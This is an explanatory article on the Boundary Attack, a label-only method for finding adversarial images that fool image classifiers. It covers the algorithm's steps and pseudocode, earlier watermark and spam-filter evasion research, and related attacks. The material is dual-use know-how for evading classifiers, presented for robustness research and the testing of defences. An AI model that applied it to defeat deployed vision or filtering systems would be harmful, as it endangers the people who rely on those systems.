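# The Boundary Attack: finding adversarial images from predicted labels alone

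## The problem: changing a classifier's answer when only the label is visible

The Boundary Attack is an algorithm for finding small changes to an image that make a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, return a different category. The attacker only needs to submit images and read the category that comes back, without access to the classifier's inner workings. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the attack at the University of Tübingen in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They were motivated partly by safety, since a car is dangerous if its vision system mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. They also wanted a better test of defences, because a fragile model can seem robust when a weak attack fails against it.

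### Images, scores and labels

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the list has n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 entries. The list is a vector, a point in a space of n dimensions. Each entry has to stay between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after division by 255.

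A classifier is a function F that takes an image x and returns a score for each category. The label is the category with the highest score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that the scores are very often not probabilities, though people often read them that way.

The gradient of a score at x is a list of n rates of change, one for each pixel value. Each rate is how fast the score rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the whole list in a single backward pass.

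An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an image that looks unchanged to a person but receives a different label. Brendel and colleagues give the case of VGG-19, a standard image network, which may recognise a tiger cat perfectly well and then return "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and its size here is its Euclidean or L2 length:

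‖x − o‖₂ = √( (x₁ − o₁)² + … + (xₙ − oₙ)² )

L2 length is only a rough measure of visibility, as an example not taken from the papers shows. On the 0-to-1 scale, raising all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255 produces a perturbation of length √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52. Switching one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 produces one of length 1. A person would hardly notice the first change, although it is larger in L2 length, but might spot the second as a coloured dot.

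### The task as an optimisation problem

Let o be the original image, which the classifier labels correctly. Let c(x) equal 1 if an image x passes some chosen yes-or-no test, the adversarial criterion, and 0 if it fails. The attacker then wants to

minimise ‖x − o‖₂ over all valid images x, subject to c(x) = 1.

The attacker has both o and x, and can compute the distance between the two images, and the direction that shortens it, without querying the classifier. The only difficulty is the constraint c(x) = 1. The images that satisfy it make up the adversarial region, for which the attacker has no formula. The attacker can explore this region only by submitting images one at a time and receiving one answer for each. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer state the same problem in *SurFree*, a faster label-only attack from 2021, call it hard, and settle for an approximate solution.

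The solution lies on the decision boundary, the surface between the adversarial region and the rest of image space. If an adversarial image is not on the boundary, all the images immediately around it are adversarial too, so the attacker could move it slightly closer to o and it would still be adversarial.

The attacker can choose among many criteria for success. An untargeted attack accepts any label other than that of o. A targeted attack accepts only one label, chosen beforehand. The images that satisfy it are a subset of those that satisfy the untargeted criterion, so the nearest one is never closer to o and is often farther away. A top-k criterion requires the original label to drop out of the classifier's k highest-ranked labels, which is stricter than requiring only the top label to change. In speech recognition, where the output is a sentence, a natural criterion is a threshold on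 the word-error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Brendel and colleagues also mention thresholds on confidence scores, for systems that reveal them. The criterion does not have to be smooth, because the algorithm never differentiates it. The algorithm needs only a starting image that meets the criterion, however far from o, and a way to check whether each new image meets it.

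"Adversarial" therefore has a broader meaning here than usual. Brendel and colleagues note in a footnote that the model's decision on an adversarial image need not be wrong. Suppose o shows a tiger cat and the target label is "dalmatian". An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a dalmatian satisfies c(x) = 1 and counts as adversarial, though it is very far from o. The label becomes wrong only once the attacker has moved the image so close to o that people see a cat.

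### What the attacker gets to see

Researchers often divide attacks into "white-box" attacks and "black-box" or "oracle" attacks. Brendel and colleagues considered the term "oracle" uninformative and sorted attacks into four classes by the information each one needs.

Gradient-based attacks need the most information about the classifier. They use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack takes many gradient steps to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A defender can thwart all of these attacks by gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless without moving the decision boundary much. A defence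 called defensive distillation turned out to do this.

Score-based attacks do without the gradient but read the scores and reconstruct the gradient from them. Li and colleagues give the formula behind ZOO, a well-known attack of this class. To find the rate of change for pixel value i, the attacker nudges that value up and down by a small amount h and computes

( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

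where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. That is two queries per pixel value, or 301,056 queries for one full gradient at ImageNet size, and the inventors of ZOO had to add shortcuts for large images. Random elements inside the model, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network), badly disturb these estimates.

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the same data as the target model or similar data, uses the substitute's gradients to compute an adversarial image, and submits that image to the target. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others. Brendel and colleagues report success rates of 100% in some scenarios when the attacker uses several substitutes at once. However, the attack requires access to training data. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had also found that training a model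 on adversarial images made with a collection of substitutes was an effective defence, and it withstood nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

Decision-based attacks, also known as hard-label attacks, use only the final output: the top label or the transcribed sentence. Brendel and colleagues argued that this neglected class deserved its own name because deployed systems rarely reveal scores, and because the defences just described interfere with information that a label-only attacker never uses. The first argument is a little weakened by their own test on Clarifai, a commercial service that did return confidence scores for the categories it reported, though they withheld those scores from the algorithm.

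### Why small changes around the original reveal nothing

The ZOO formula also makes plain what the label-only attacker lacks. Replace the score F with the criterion c and centre the estimate on the original image:

( c(o + h·eᵢ) − c(o − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Suppose the nearest adversarial image lies at distance D from o. Every image closer than D then has c = 0. If h is smaller than D, both terms are zero, and so is the estimated gradient for every pixel. Choosing better directions does not help, because c is 0 in every direction up to distance D. If the attacker could see a score, the same small change might lower it from 0.97 to 0.96, and the attacker could keep moving in the direction that reduced it. Li and colleagues similarly point out that the losses gradient attacks optimise are ill-defined when only labels are available.

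The attacker can take bigger steps away from o in a random direction until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues count this as a decision-based attack, though a naive one. The perturbations it produces are visible and orders of magnitude larger than those from the other classes of attack.

Labels become informative near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can change the answer. The Boundary Attack therefore approaches the boundary from the adversarial side, starting well inside that region with random noise or a photograph of something else. This starting image is far from the original image o, but it is already adversarial, and every later improvement keeps it so. An attacker who starts at o instead has no adversarial image if they run out of queries before reaching the boundary.

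Brendel and colleagues wrote that starting from a large perturbation and shrinking it "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks". That seems fair for attacks on neural networks, but people had already used this approach in watermarking and spam filtering.

### Label-only attacks before 2017

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner hides in an image, and a detector is a program that reports whether the pattern is there. Someone who wants to remove the mark and keep the picture faces the same problem as above, with "marked" and "unmarked" as the two labels. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) showed that the two optimisation problems are identical and observed that the two research communities had been solving them without noticing the overlap. Maho and colleagues trace the watermark attacks back to 1997. In their view, that literature already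 contained every ingredient of modern label-only attacks, including binary search for a point on the boundary and estimation of a gradient there. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) required only the detector's binary output and no knowledge of its detection function.

Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, came closer still to the Boundary Attack. They had entered a public contest that provided three watermarked images and online access to a detector whose design was secret. They first damaged a large set of an image's frequency coefficients (numbers that describe its coarse and fine patterns) until the detector no longer found the mark. Then they restored the coefficients one at a time, damaging a coefficient again if restoring it brought the mark back. After some tuning, changing four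 of roughly 49,000 coefficients was enough to make one image's mark undetectable. The paper also describes a "noise snake", which adds a random vector to the image, keeps it if the detector still finds the mark, discards it otherwise, and repeats. The Boundary Attack used very nearly the same rule for accepting a step ten years later. But the snake has the reverse purpose, as it grows away from its starting image to expose the shape of the detection region.

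These attacks worked on photographs, but they had not been tested on a network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object. Craver and colleagues relied on detection regions with simple shapes, such as a cone. Quiring and colleagues argued that the blind Newton attack also applies to non-linear learned classifiers, but its guarantee of an optimal solution covers only convex boundaries. Their experiments covered a watermark detector and decision trees. Brendel and colleagues cite none of the watermarking work.

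The Boundary Attack paper cites earlier research on spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how a spammer could get a message past a filter with the fewest edits, knowing only which test messages get through. One of their algorithms starts from a legitimate message, which it treats as a heavily edited version of the spam. It then undoes edits, or replaces two edits with one, as long as the filter keeps accepting the result. For a linear filter whose features are whether each word is present, they proved that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of edits. They tested the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search never found a first word that mattered. In the remaining runs, it came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time, and the median number of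 queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

The proof depends entirely on the filter being linear. In a linear filter, each word has one fixed weight and changes the score by the same amount in every message. In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on all the other pixels, so pixels have no fixed weights to exploit.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2012, relaxed this assumption. They allowed any classifier that divides the space into two sets of which one is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. If the attacker measures changes by the sum of their absolute values, their algorithms need a number of queries that grows only polynomially with n. L2 distance is a different matter. When the convex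 set is the one that the attacker has to escape, they proved that any algorithm that guarantees a result within a factor k of the smallest distance needs, in the worst case, at least

( k² / (k² − 1) )^((n − 2)/2)

queries, provided that the attacker's initial upper and lower bounds on that distance differ by more than the factor k. Putting in k = 2 and n = 150,528, which is a calculation of ImageNet size that the paper does not make, gives about 10^9,400. When the convex set is the one that the attacker wants to enter, the number of queries is polynomial but of order n⁵, apart from logarithmic factors, and n⁵ at this size is about 8 × 10²⁵.

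The lower bound applies to the worst-case convex set. An attack may still do well on the networks people build, but nobody can promise that a label-only attack will always get near the smallest L2 perturbation with a practical number of queries. The algorithms' guarantees do not carry over to deep networks, where either set may be non-convex.

Deep learning research had produced one label-only method. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues generated synthetic images, collected the target model's labels for them and trained a substitute on the result, so the transfer attack no longer needed the target's training data. According to Brendel and colleagues, this works well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which images of the same class look much alike. Nobody had yet shown that it scales to ImageNet, or even to CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. Li and colleagues add that it does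 poorly when the attacker wants one particular label. An older method by Battista Biggio and colleagues also trained its substitute on the target's labels, but the attacker had to know the distribution the training data came from.

In a preprint posted in December 2017, Brendel and colleagues wrote that no effective decision-based attack existed for deep networks on natural images like those in ImageNet. They released the code in Foolbox, a Python toolbox for testing the robustness of models. The paper, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, appeared in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

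## The random step: sideways, then towards the original

The Boundary Attack must start from an image that is already adversarial. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues generate one by drawing each pixel value independently and uniformly between 0 and 255. If the classifier gives this noise the same label as the original image o, they discard it and draw again. With a thousand categories, they should rarely need to redraw, unless the classifier puts nearly all noise images in one category and o is in that category too.

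Uniform noise is very far from o. On the 0-to-1 scale, the squared difference between a uniformly random value and an original value v averages 1/12 + (v − 1/2)². Summing over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image and taking the square root gives a distance of about 112 if o is mid-grey all over, and about 224 if all its values are 0 or 1. A photograph lies somewhere in between. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

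Noise is a poor starting point for a targeted attack because the classifier might never label it "dalmatian", however many times the attacker redraws it. Brendel and colleagues instead start from any image that the model places in the target class. In their experiments, they used a correctly classified image of that class.

Foolbox has a different default for untargeted attacks. It blends o with uniform noise and raises the share of noise, in up to 1,000 small steps, until the label changes. This is the naive label-only attack, used as a first stage. A blend with noise share t is t times as far from o as the pure noise is. If the label of a mid-grey original changes at t = 0.3, the attack starts at a distance of about 34 instead of 112. Users can also supply their own starting image, which *Decision-based attacks*, a documentation page for an older version of Foolbox, recommends "in particular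 for targeted attacks".

For targeted attacks, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, searched the ImageNet validation set for the image of the target class closest to o. They then ran a binary search along the straight line between the two images, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends had different labels. This typically reached the decision boundary in fewer than ten queries, whereas Foolbox's scan can take hundreds. But the scan begins at o, so it finds the first crossing on the line to within one blending step, while a binary search may settle on a later crossing if the line meets the boundary more than once. Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, started even closer, from an image produced by a transfer-based attack. A closer start saves queries and can also affect where the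 walk ends.

### The conditions on a proposal

Let x be the current adversarial image and d = ‖x − o‖₂ its distance from the original. The algorithm proposes a new image x + η, where η is a random perturbation. Brendel and colleagues want η to be as random as possible (in technical terms, to have maximum entropy) while meeting three conditions:

- Valid pixels: 0 ≤ xᵢ + ηᵢ ≤ 255 for every pixel value i.
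- Relative size δ: ‖η‖₂ = δ·d.
- Relative progress ε: d − ‖x + η − o‖₂ = ε·d.

Both δ and ε are small, and Foolbox starts each at 0.01. They set the step lengths as fractions of d, so the steps shrink as the image approaches o.

The paper uses the letter d inconsistently. The box that summarises the algorithm defines it as the squared distance, but the conditions make sense only if d is the distance itself. For a noise image at distance 112, the squared distance is 12,544, so δ = 0.01 would give a move of length 125, which is more than the distance to o. Brunner and colleagues, who cite the original source code, also describe both step sizes as relative to the current distance.

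The size condition puts the proposal on a small sphere of radius δd around x, and the progress condition puts it on a large sphere of radius (1 − ε)d around o. In three dimensions two such spheres meet in a circle, and in n dimensions they meet in a sphere with n − 2 dimensions. A program could easily pick a random point on this intersection.

Brendel and colleagues say only that sampling from the full distribution is difficult in practice. A rough calculation suggests that the limited pixel range causes the difficulty. Adding Gaussian noise of relative size 0.01 to a uniform noise image at distance 112 from a mid-grey original changes the typical value by 0.0029 on the 0-to-1 scale. This pushes about 350 of the 150,528 values, all already close to 0 or 1, out of the valid range. Redrawing until every value stays inside would take an impractical number of attempts. Brendel and colleagues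 therefore used a heuristic that meets the conditions approximately.

### From Gaussian noise to a proposal

The heuristic builds the proposal from two moves, an orthogonal step and a source step. The direction from the current image to the original is u = (o − x)/d. One proposal takes six operations.

1. Draw a list g of n independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
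2. Remove the part of g that lies along the line to o, which leaves g⊥ = g − (g·u)u.
3. Rescale the result to length δd: s = δ·d·g⊥ / ‖g⊥‖₂.
4. Add s to the current image and project the sum back onto the sphere of radius d around o: y = o + d·(x + s − o) / ‖x + s − o‖₂.
5. Clip y, which means setting any pixel value below the valid range to the minimum and any value above it to the maximum.
6. Move towards the original by the fraction ε: z = y + ε(o − y).

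The classifier's answer decides whether z replaces x; if the test fails, x stays.

Published descriptions of this step differ slightly. Brendel and colleagues mention scaling, clipping and projecting the noise, but not removing the part along the line to o. Brunner and colleagues report that the default configuration does remove it. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas in which the attacker adds the scaled noise as drawn and then projects the result. For images of realistic size the choice makes almost no difference, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given line.

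The projection removes the small increase in distance caused by the sideways move s. Because s is at right angles to the line between x and o, Pythagoras' theorem puts x + s at distance d√(1 + δ²) from o, which is farther than x by about δ²/2 as a fraction of d. This increase matters because ε is also small. Brunner and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002. With those values, the sideways move alone would add 0.125% to the distance, and a complete step without the projection would shorten the distance by only 0.075% instead of 0.2%. If ε were smaller than about δ²/2, a step without the projection would leave the image farther from o than before.

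Clipping never increases the distance to o. Every value of o lies within the valid range, so moving a stray value of y back to the edge of the range brings it closer to the corresponding value of o. After clipping, y may therefore lie slightly inside the sphere. Wiyatno and colleagues clip again after the move towards o. With exact arithmetic this changes nothing, because z = (1 − ε)y + εo is a weighted average of two valid images and is therefore valid.

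Leaving clipping aside, the whole step amounts to a turn and a shrink. The perturbation x − o becomes

z − o = (1 − ε) · (x − o + s) / √(1 + δ²).

The orthogonal step rotates the perturbation around o by an angle whose tangent is δ (about 0.6° for δ = 0.01) without changing its length. The source step keeps the new direction and multiplies the length by 1 − ε. The progress condition therefore holds exactly for any noise the algorithm draws.

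Brendel and colleagues write that the size condition holds approximately for high-dimensional inputs and small δ and ε, but ε also has to be much smaller than δ. In the heuristic, δ sets only the length of the sideways move, and the move towards o adds to it. With Foolbox's starting values, δ = ε = 0.01, the total move is about 1.41% of d, not 1%. The exact conditions would be useless at those values. The two spheres meet only if δ is at least ε, and when δ equals ε they touch at a single point, on the straight line to o. The only permitted proposal would be a step straight towards the original, whereas the heuristic still makes a random sideways move.

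### One step in two dimensions

A small example shows why the sideways move has to come before the move towards o. Suppose an "image" has only two values, with no limit on either, the original is o = (0, 0), and an image is adversarial if its first value is at least 1. The decision boundary is then a vertical line, and the nearest adversarial image is (1, 0), at distance 1. Let the current image be x = (1, 3) and set δ = ε = 0.1.

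The current distance is √(1² + 3²) = √10 ≈ 3.16. The image lies exactly on the boundary, so no move straight towards o can succeed. For example, shortening the distance by 10% gives (0.9, 2.7), whose first value is below 1.

Now suppose the random draw is g = (0.5, −1.2). The part of g along the line to o is (−0.31, −0.93), and removing it leaves (0.81, −0.27), which points to the right and slightly down. Rescaling this to a tenth of the current distance gives s = (0.3, −0.1). The sum x + s = (1.3, 2.9) is 3.18 away from o. Projecting it back to the original distance of 3.16 gives about (1.29, 2.89), which is adversarial and now some distance from the boundary. Moving 10% of the way to o then gives about (1.16, 2.60). The first value is still above 1, so the image is still adversarial, and its distance from o has fallen from 3.16 to 2.85. From (1.29, 2.89), any source step up to about 23%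 would have kept the image adversarial.

In two dimensions, the only other sideways direction is the opposite one. It leads to (0.7, 3.1) and, after the projection, to about (0.70, 3.08). The first value has dropped below 1, so the image is no longer adversarial and the proposal fails. The algorithm can't tell in advance which direction will keep the image adversarial, so it has to draw one and query the classifier.

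### Random directions in many dimensions

In an image with only two pixel values, half of all random steps help and half hurt, but in one with 150,528 values, nearly all of a random step goes in directions unrelated to the boundary.

We can see how much is left by rescaling the noise g to length 1, so that the squares of its n components add up to 1. Shi and colleagues show that the expected squares are proportional to the variances of the underlying random numbers. Here all the variances are equal, so each square is 1/n on average, and the typical size of a component is 1/√n. The same is true along directions other than the pixel axes, because rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise with equal variances.

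A random direction therefore has a component of only about 1/√n along any direction fixed beforehand, so the two are almost perpendicular when n is large. For n = 150,528, that component is about 1/388. It is smaller than this in about two draws out of three, and more than five times this size in fewer than one in a million.

Removing the part of the noise along the line to o therefore makes little difference. That part is about 1/388 as long as the noise itself, and the projection cancels its effect on the distance. But in the two-dimensional example, it was longer than the part that remained.

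Progress is harder in high dimensions. If we add 150,526 values to the example, all 0 in both o and x, and keep the same rule for adversarial images, a random sideways step still has length 0.316. But even when it points towards the adversarial side, it typically raises the first value by only about 0.0008. The projection then scales the whole perturbation down by 0.5%, which lowers the first value by about 0.005 and puts the image on the wrong side of the boundary. At δ = 0.01 the gain is ten times smaller but the loss is a hundred times smaller, so after a typical step towards the adversarial side, the image now stays adversarial. However, the source step can then be at most about 0.003% of the distance, compared with 23% in two dimensions. Useful values of δ and ε thus depend on the surroundings of the current image, and the attack adjusts both as it goes.

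The same rule gives the change to each pixel value. The first sideways step from uniform noise, at distance 112 and with δ = 0.01, has length 1.12, or about 0.74 of a brightness level per value when spread over all the values. The changes shrink with the distance and soon become a small fraction of a level. The algorithm needs fractional pixel values to keep track of them, and the original implementation used 64-bit numbers, a precaution that Foolbox later dropped. An attacker who could only upload files with whole-number pixel values would lose most of such a small step to rounding.

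### The objection to independent pixel noise

Brendel and colleagues were surprised that such simple noise works. They had expected the best proposal distribution to depend on the kind of data and the model, but independent Gaussian noise did well on every vision task they tried. They suggested improving the attack by learning a suitable distribution for a given model, or by using recent successes and failures to adjust the next draw.

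Brunner and colleagues were more critical of independent noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but this noise changes each pixel separately, so the attack uses its queries to test patterns that do not occur in natural images. These patterns are mostly fine grain, which is easy to filter out. Most of the winning defences in a 2017 competition relied on denoising, median filters or random transformations of the image.

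Brunner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian draw with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern used for textures in computer graphics. The success rate of targeted attacks on an ImageNet network within 15,000 queries rose from 33% to 57%. An attack counted as successful if it brought the length of the perturbation below 25.89, equivalent to changing every value of their somewhat larger images by 0.05. Filters cannot explain the gain, because the target was an ordinary pretrained network. They infer that smooth patterns include a higher proportion of directions that lead to adversarial images.

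The 1/√n rule may explain this. If the smooth patterns have only m independent dimensions, a random smooth pattern has a component of about 1/√m along any given smooth direction. With an illustrative m of 1,500, that would be ten times as much as with independent noise. The advantage exists only if the useful direction is smooth. When the closest adversarial image differs from o in fine detail, smooth noise may never reach it, whereas independent noise excludes no direction. Perlin noise therefore suits an attacker with few queries better than one who wants the smallest possible perturbation. Brunner and colleagues said they cared about the early stages of an attack. They also tried Perlin noise on defended networks in a 2018 contest that allowed 1,000 queries per image, where it reduced the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1.

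Shi and colleagues kept the Gaussian distribution but made the spread for each pixel value proportional to its current perturbation, and shifted the mean away from draws that had just failed. The second change is close to what Brendel and colleagues had proposed. For the first, Shi and colleagues offer a proof that this choice of spread maximises the expected reduction in distance. But they describe the Boundary Attack without the projection onto the sphere, so in their version the distance after a step depends on the direction of the noise. The proof does not apply to the original algorithm, where every proposal that passes shortens the distance by the same fraction ε. Customised noise can help there only if more proposals pass the classifier's test or if it allows a larger ε.

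## Accept or reject: what kind of random walk this is

Brendel and colleagues give two versions of the rule for keeping a proposal. The minimal version, in the box that summarises the algorithm, builds the complete proposal, queries the classifier once, and keeps the new image if it is adversarial. The fuller version, which they describe when they explain the step sizes, queries the classifier after the orthogonal step and again after the source step. One iteration of the fuller version looks like this:

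```
x = current adversarial image,  o = original image

y = x after a random orthogonal step of relative size δ,
    projected back to the same distance from o and clipped
query y
if y is not adversarial:
    keep x
else:
    z = y + ε(o − y)
    query z
    if z is adversarial:
        x = z
    else:
        keep x
```

The minimal version queries only z. Querying y as well shows which of the two moves failed, which is needed to adjust δ and ε separately. But if half of the sideways moves pass, an iteration then takes 1.5 queries on average instead of one.

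Both versions keep the same images when the decision boundary is flat, by an argument that is not in the paper. The images o, z and y lie on a straight line, in that order, and the line crosses a flat boundary only once. If z is adversarial and o is not, the crossing lies between them, so y must be adversarial too. The first test therefore never blocks a proposal that the minimal version would have kept. If the boundary is curved, the line can cross it several times, and the fuller version may discard a y whose z would have passed.

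Brendel and colleagues do not specify what happens when y passes and z fails. The pseudocode keeps x, in line with the minimal version. Keeping y would also be safe, since y is adversarial and no farther from o than x is, and it would require no extra query.

### What the rule guarantees

Every image the attack keeps has passed the adversarial criterion, because the starting image passed it and only an image that passes can replace the current one.

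The distance to o never rises either. Rejected proposals leave it unchanged, and k accepted proposals with the same ε reduce it to at most (1 − ε)ᵏ times its starting value. For example, a hundred accepted proposals at ε = 0.01 reduce it to at most about 37%. When ε is extremely small, rounding errors could outweigh the reduction, but a program can guard against this by comparing the distances before and after each proposal, which takes no query.

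The attacker can therefore stop at any time and still have a valid adversarial image. Early in a run, that image may not be useful, because it still looks like noise or the photograph the attack started from.

These guarantees assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. If the model contains random elements, an image may pass once by luck, and the attack never checks it again. Suppose 1% of non-adversarial proposals pass this way. An attack that submits a hundred of them will accept one on average and then continue from an image that usually fails the test. This simple rule has no protection against lucky passes, although Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope with randomness better than other attacks. Repeating the query before accepting an image would provide some protection.

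### Is it rejection sampling?

Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as "rejection sampling along the boundary". In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw independent samples from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly. One draws a point x from an easier distribution q and accepts it with probability p(x) / (M·q(x)), where the constant M is large enough that this ratio never exceeds 1. The accepted points follow p exactly. For instance, to sample uniformly from an irregular shape, one can draw uniform points in a box around it and discard those outside the shape.

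The start of an untargeted attack is rejection sampling in this sense, because redrawing the noise until it is adversarial gives a uniform sample from the adversarial region. The rest of the attack differs because each proposal depends on the last image kept, so the images are not independent. The attacker also wants a single image close to o, regardless of the distribution the images follow.

The name still fits each accepted move on its own. When a proposal fails, x stays the same, so the attack draws again from the same distribution as long as δ and ε don't change. The next image it keeps is therefore a random draw from the proposals at x that pass the test. The whole attack is a chain of these draws, each starting where the last one ended. The evolution strategy in *Markov Chain Analysis of Evolution Strategies on a Linear Constraint Optimization Problem* (2014) redraws any candidate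 that violates its constraint until one is allowed, which is equivalent to staying at x and trying again.

### Three related methods

Metropolis sampling also produces a chain of dependent points, which it uses to sample from a probability distribution p. From the current point x, it proposes a nearby point x′, chosen so that proposing x′ from x is as likely as proposing x from x′. It moves to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)), and otherwise stays at x and counts x again as a sample. In the long run, the share of samples in each region approaches that region's probability under p.

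If p is uniform over the adversarial region, this rule accepts every adversarial proposal and rejects all others, just as the Boundary Attack does. But the Boundary Attack's proposals are not symmetric, since they always move closer to o and can never go back. Without that bias, the walk would hardly ever get close. In a ball of n = 150,528 dimensions, only about three ten-millionths of the volume lies more than 0.01% of the radius below the surface. A walk that explored the adversarial region evenly would therefore spend almost all its time far from o. (This is a rough calculation that ignores the shape of the region.)

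Metropolis sampling can also favor points near o if p(x) is proportional to exp(−‖x − o‖₂ / T) inside the adversarial region and zero outside. The temperature T controls how readily the walk accepts a step away from o. As T approaches zero, the walk stops accepting such steps. The Boundary Attack behaves like this zero-temperature limit, so it cannot escape a local minimum by temporarily moving farther from o.

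Hit-and-run sampling chooses a random line through the current point and then a random point on the part of that line inside a given set. Nelson and colleagues used it in the algorithm behind their n⁵ query count for convex sets. They start with an interval from the current point to somewhere outside the set and draw a uniform point on it. If that point falls outside the set, they cut the interval off there and draw again. Like the Boundary Attack, this walk needs only yes-or-no answers and never leaves the set.

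Nelson and colleagues need samples that represent the whole set because they average them to find the set's centre. They then cut through the centre with a plane, which very probably removes at least a third of the volume. Ignoring logarithmic factors, getting one such sample takes on the order of n³ moves, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ at ImageNet size. The Boundary Attack avoids this sampling because it doesn't need information about the rest of the adversarial region.

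Nelson and colleagues also note that hit-and-run slows down in a long, thin set, because random directions rarely line up with the long axis. They correct for this by building new directions from earlier samples. The Boundary Attack may have the same problem, but its Gaussian noise stays round throughout.

The closest relative is the (1+1) evolution strategy. It has one current solution, the parent, and creates one new solution, the child, by adding random noise. It then keeps whichever is better. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, wrote the attacker's task in a form that suits this method:

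L(x) = ‖x − o‖₂ if x is adversarial, and L(x) = +∞ if it is not.

A child replaces its parent only if L falls. In the Boundary Attack, every proposal is already closer to o, so comparing the two values of L only requires checking the label. Both methods also keep a single current solution, use Gaussian noise, and never accept a worse result. As is common in (1+1) strategies, the Boundary Attack adjusts its step size according to how often proposals succeed.

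A plain (1+1) strategy would do badly here, however. Dong and colleagues proved that if the noise has mean 0 and the same variance σ² for every pixel value, the probability that a child is better is at most

4d² / (σ²n²),

where d is the parent's distance from o. They conclude that one success takes on the order of n² draws, since nearly every random move is a sideways one.

That conclusion holds if d and σ stay fixed while n grows, but a strategy can also shrink its noise. A direct calculation, not from their paper, shows the effect at n = 150,528. If the noise is 5% as long as d, it practically never brings the image closer. At 1% it does so in about 2.6% of draws, and at 0.1% in about 42%. These figures ignore rejections by the classifier. But at 0.1% a typical success shortens the distance by only a few millionths. The Boundary Attack solves this problem with its projection and source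 step.

Dong and colleagues solved it by adding a pull towards o to the noise. Their Evolutionary Attack keeps an image only if L falls, as before, but it draws smoother noise in fewer dimensions and uses each success to learn which pixel values to vary most. Other evolution strategies also learn from failures. *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes a (1+1) method by Arnold and Hansen that reduces the noise in directions that have violated a constraint. The Boundary Attack uses past failures only to adjust its two step sizes.

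The Boundary Attack is thus best described as a (1+1) evolution strategy with a built-in move towards o. "Random walk" is also accurate, as long as readers don't take it to mean that every direction is equally likely.

### Near the boundary, not on it

The phrase "along the boundary" is also slightly inaccurate. The current image is always inside the adversarial region and almost never exactly on the boundary. At first it may be far inside, where most proposals pass and the image moves steadily towards o. The boundary starts to matter when source steps begin to fail. If y passes and z fails, the line between them crosses the boundary, so y is within about εd of it.

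Some later attacks deliberately return to the boundary. HopSkipJump, published in 2020, estimates the direction of the boundary and then uses a binary search to find it again, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) applies a similar search to rows of tabular data. It makes random changes of increasing size until the label flips, then runs a binary search between the last result with the original label and the first adversarial one, and keeps the adversarial end. That point is still slightly inside the adversarial region, but the attacker knows how close it is to the boundary.

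Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, argue that keeping every intermediate image on the boundary, as most attacks since the Boundary Attack have done, is unnecessary and wastes queries. Their attack chooses a random plane through o and the current image, and draws a triangle in it with these two images as corners and the new candidate as the third. The triangle's angles ensure that the candidate is closer to o than the current image is. If neither the candidate nor its mirror image is adversarial, the attack tries another plane. Otherwise it uses a few more queries to look for an even closer candidate.

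To test their objection, Wang and colleagues added a binary search that moved the image to the boundary after each successful triangle. The attack did best without the search, and its success rate fell as each search used more queries. The drop was largest under the strictest limit on the perturbation, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per pixel value (an L2 length of about 3.9 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels). Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the search leaving fewer queries for new triangles.

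This is good evidence against adding such searches to the Triangle Attack when queries are scarce. It is less informative about the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use binary searches to stay near the boundary. Its source steps bring it to the boundary as they shorten the distance, and the nearest adversarial image is on the boundary anyway.

The Triangle Attack's success depends more on searching smooth, low-frequency patterns than on leaving the boundary. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, the attack met the strictest limit within 1,000 queries for 51.5% of images when it used only these patterns, but for only 3.0% when it worked directly on pixel values.

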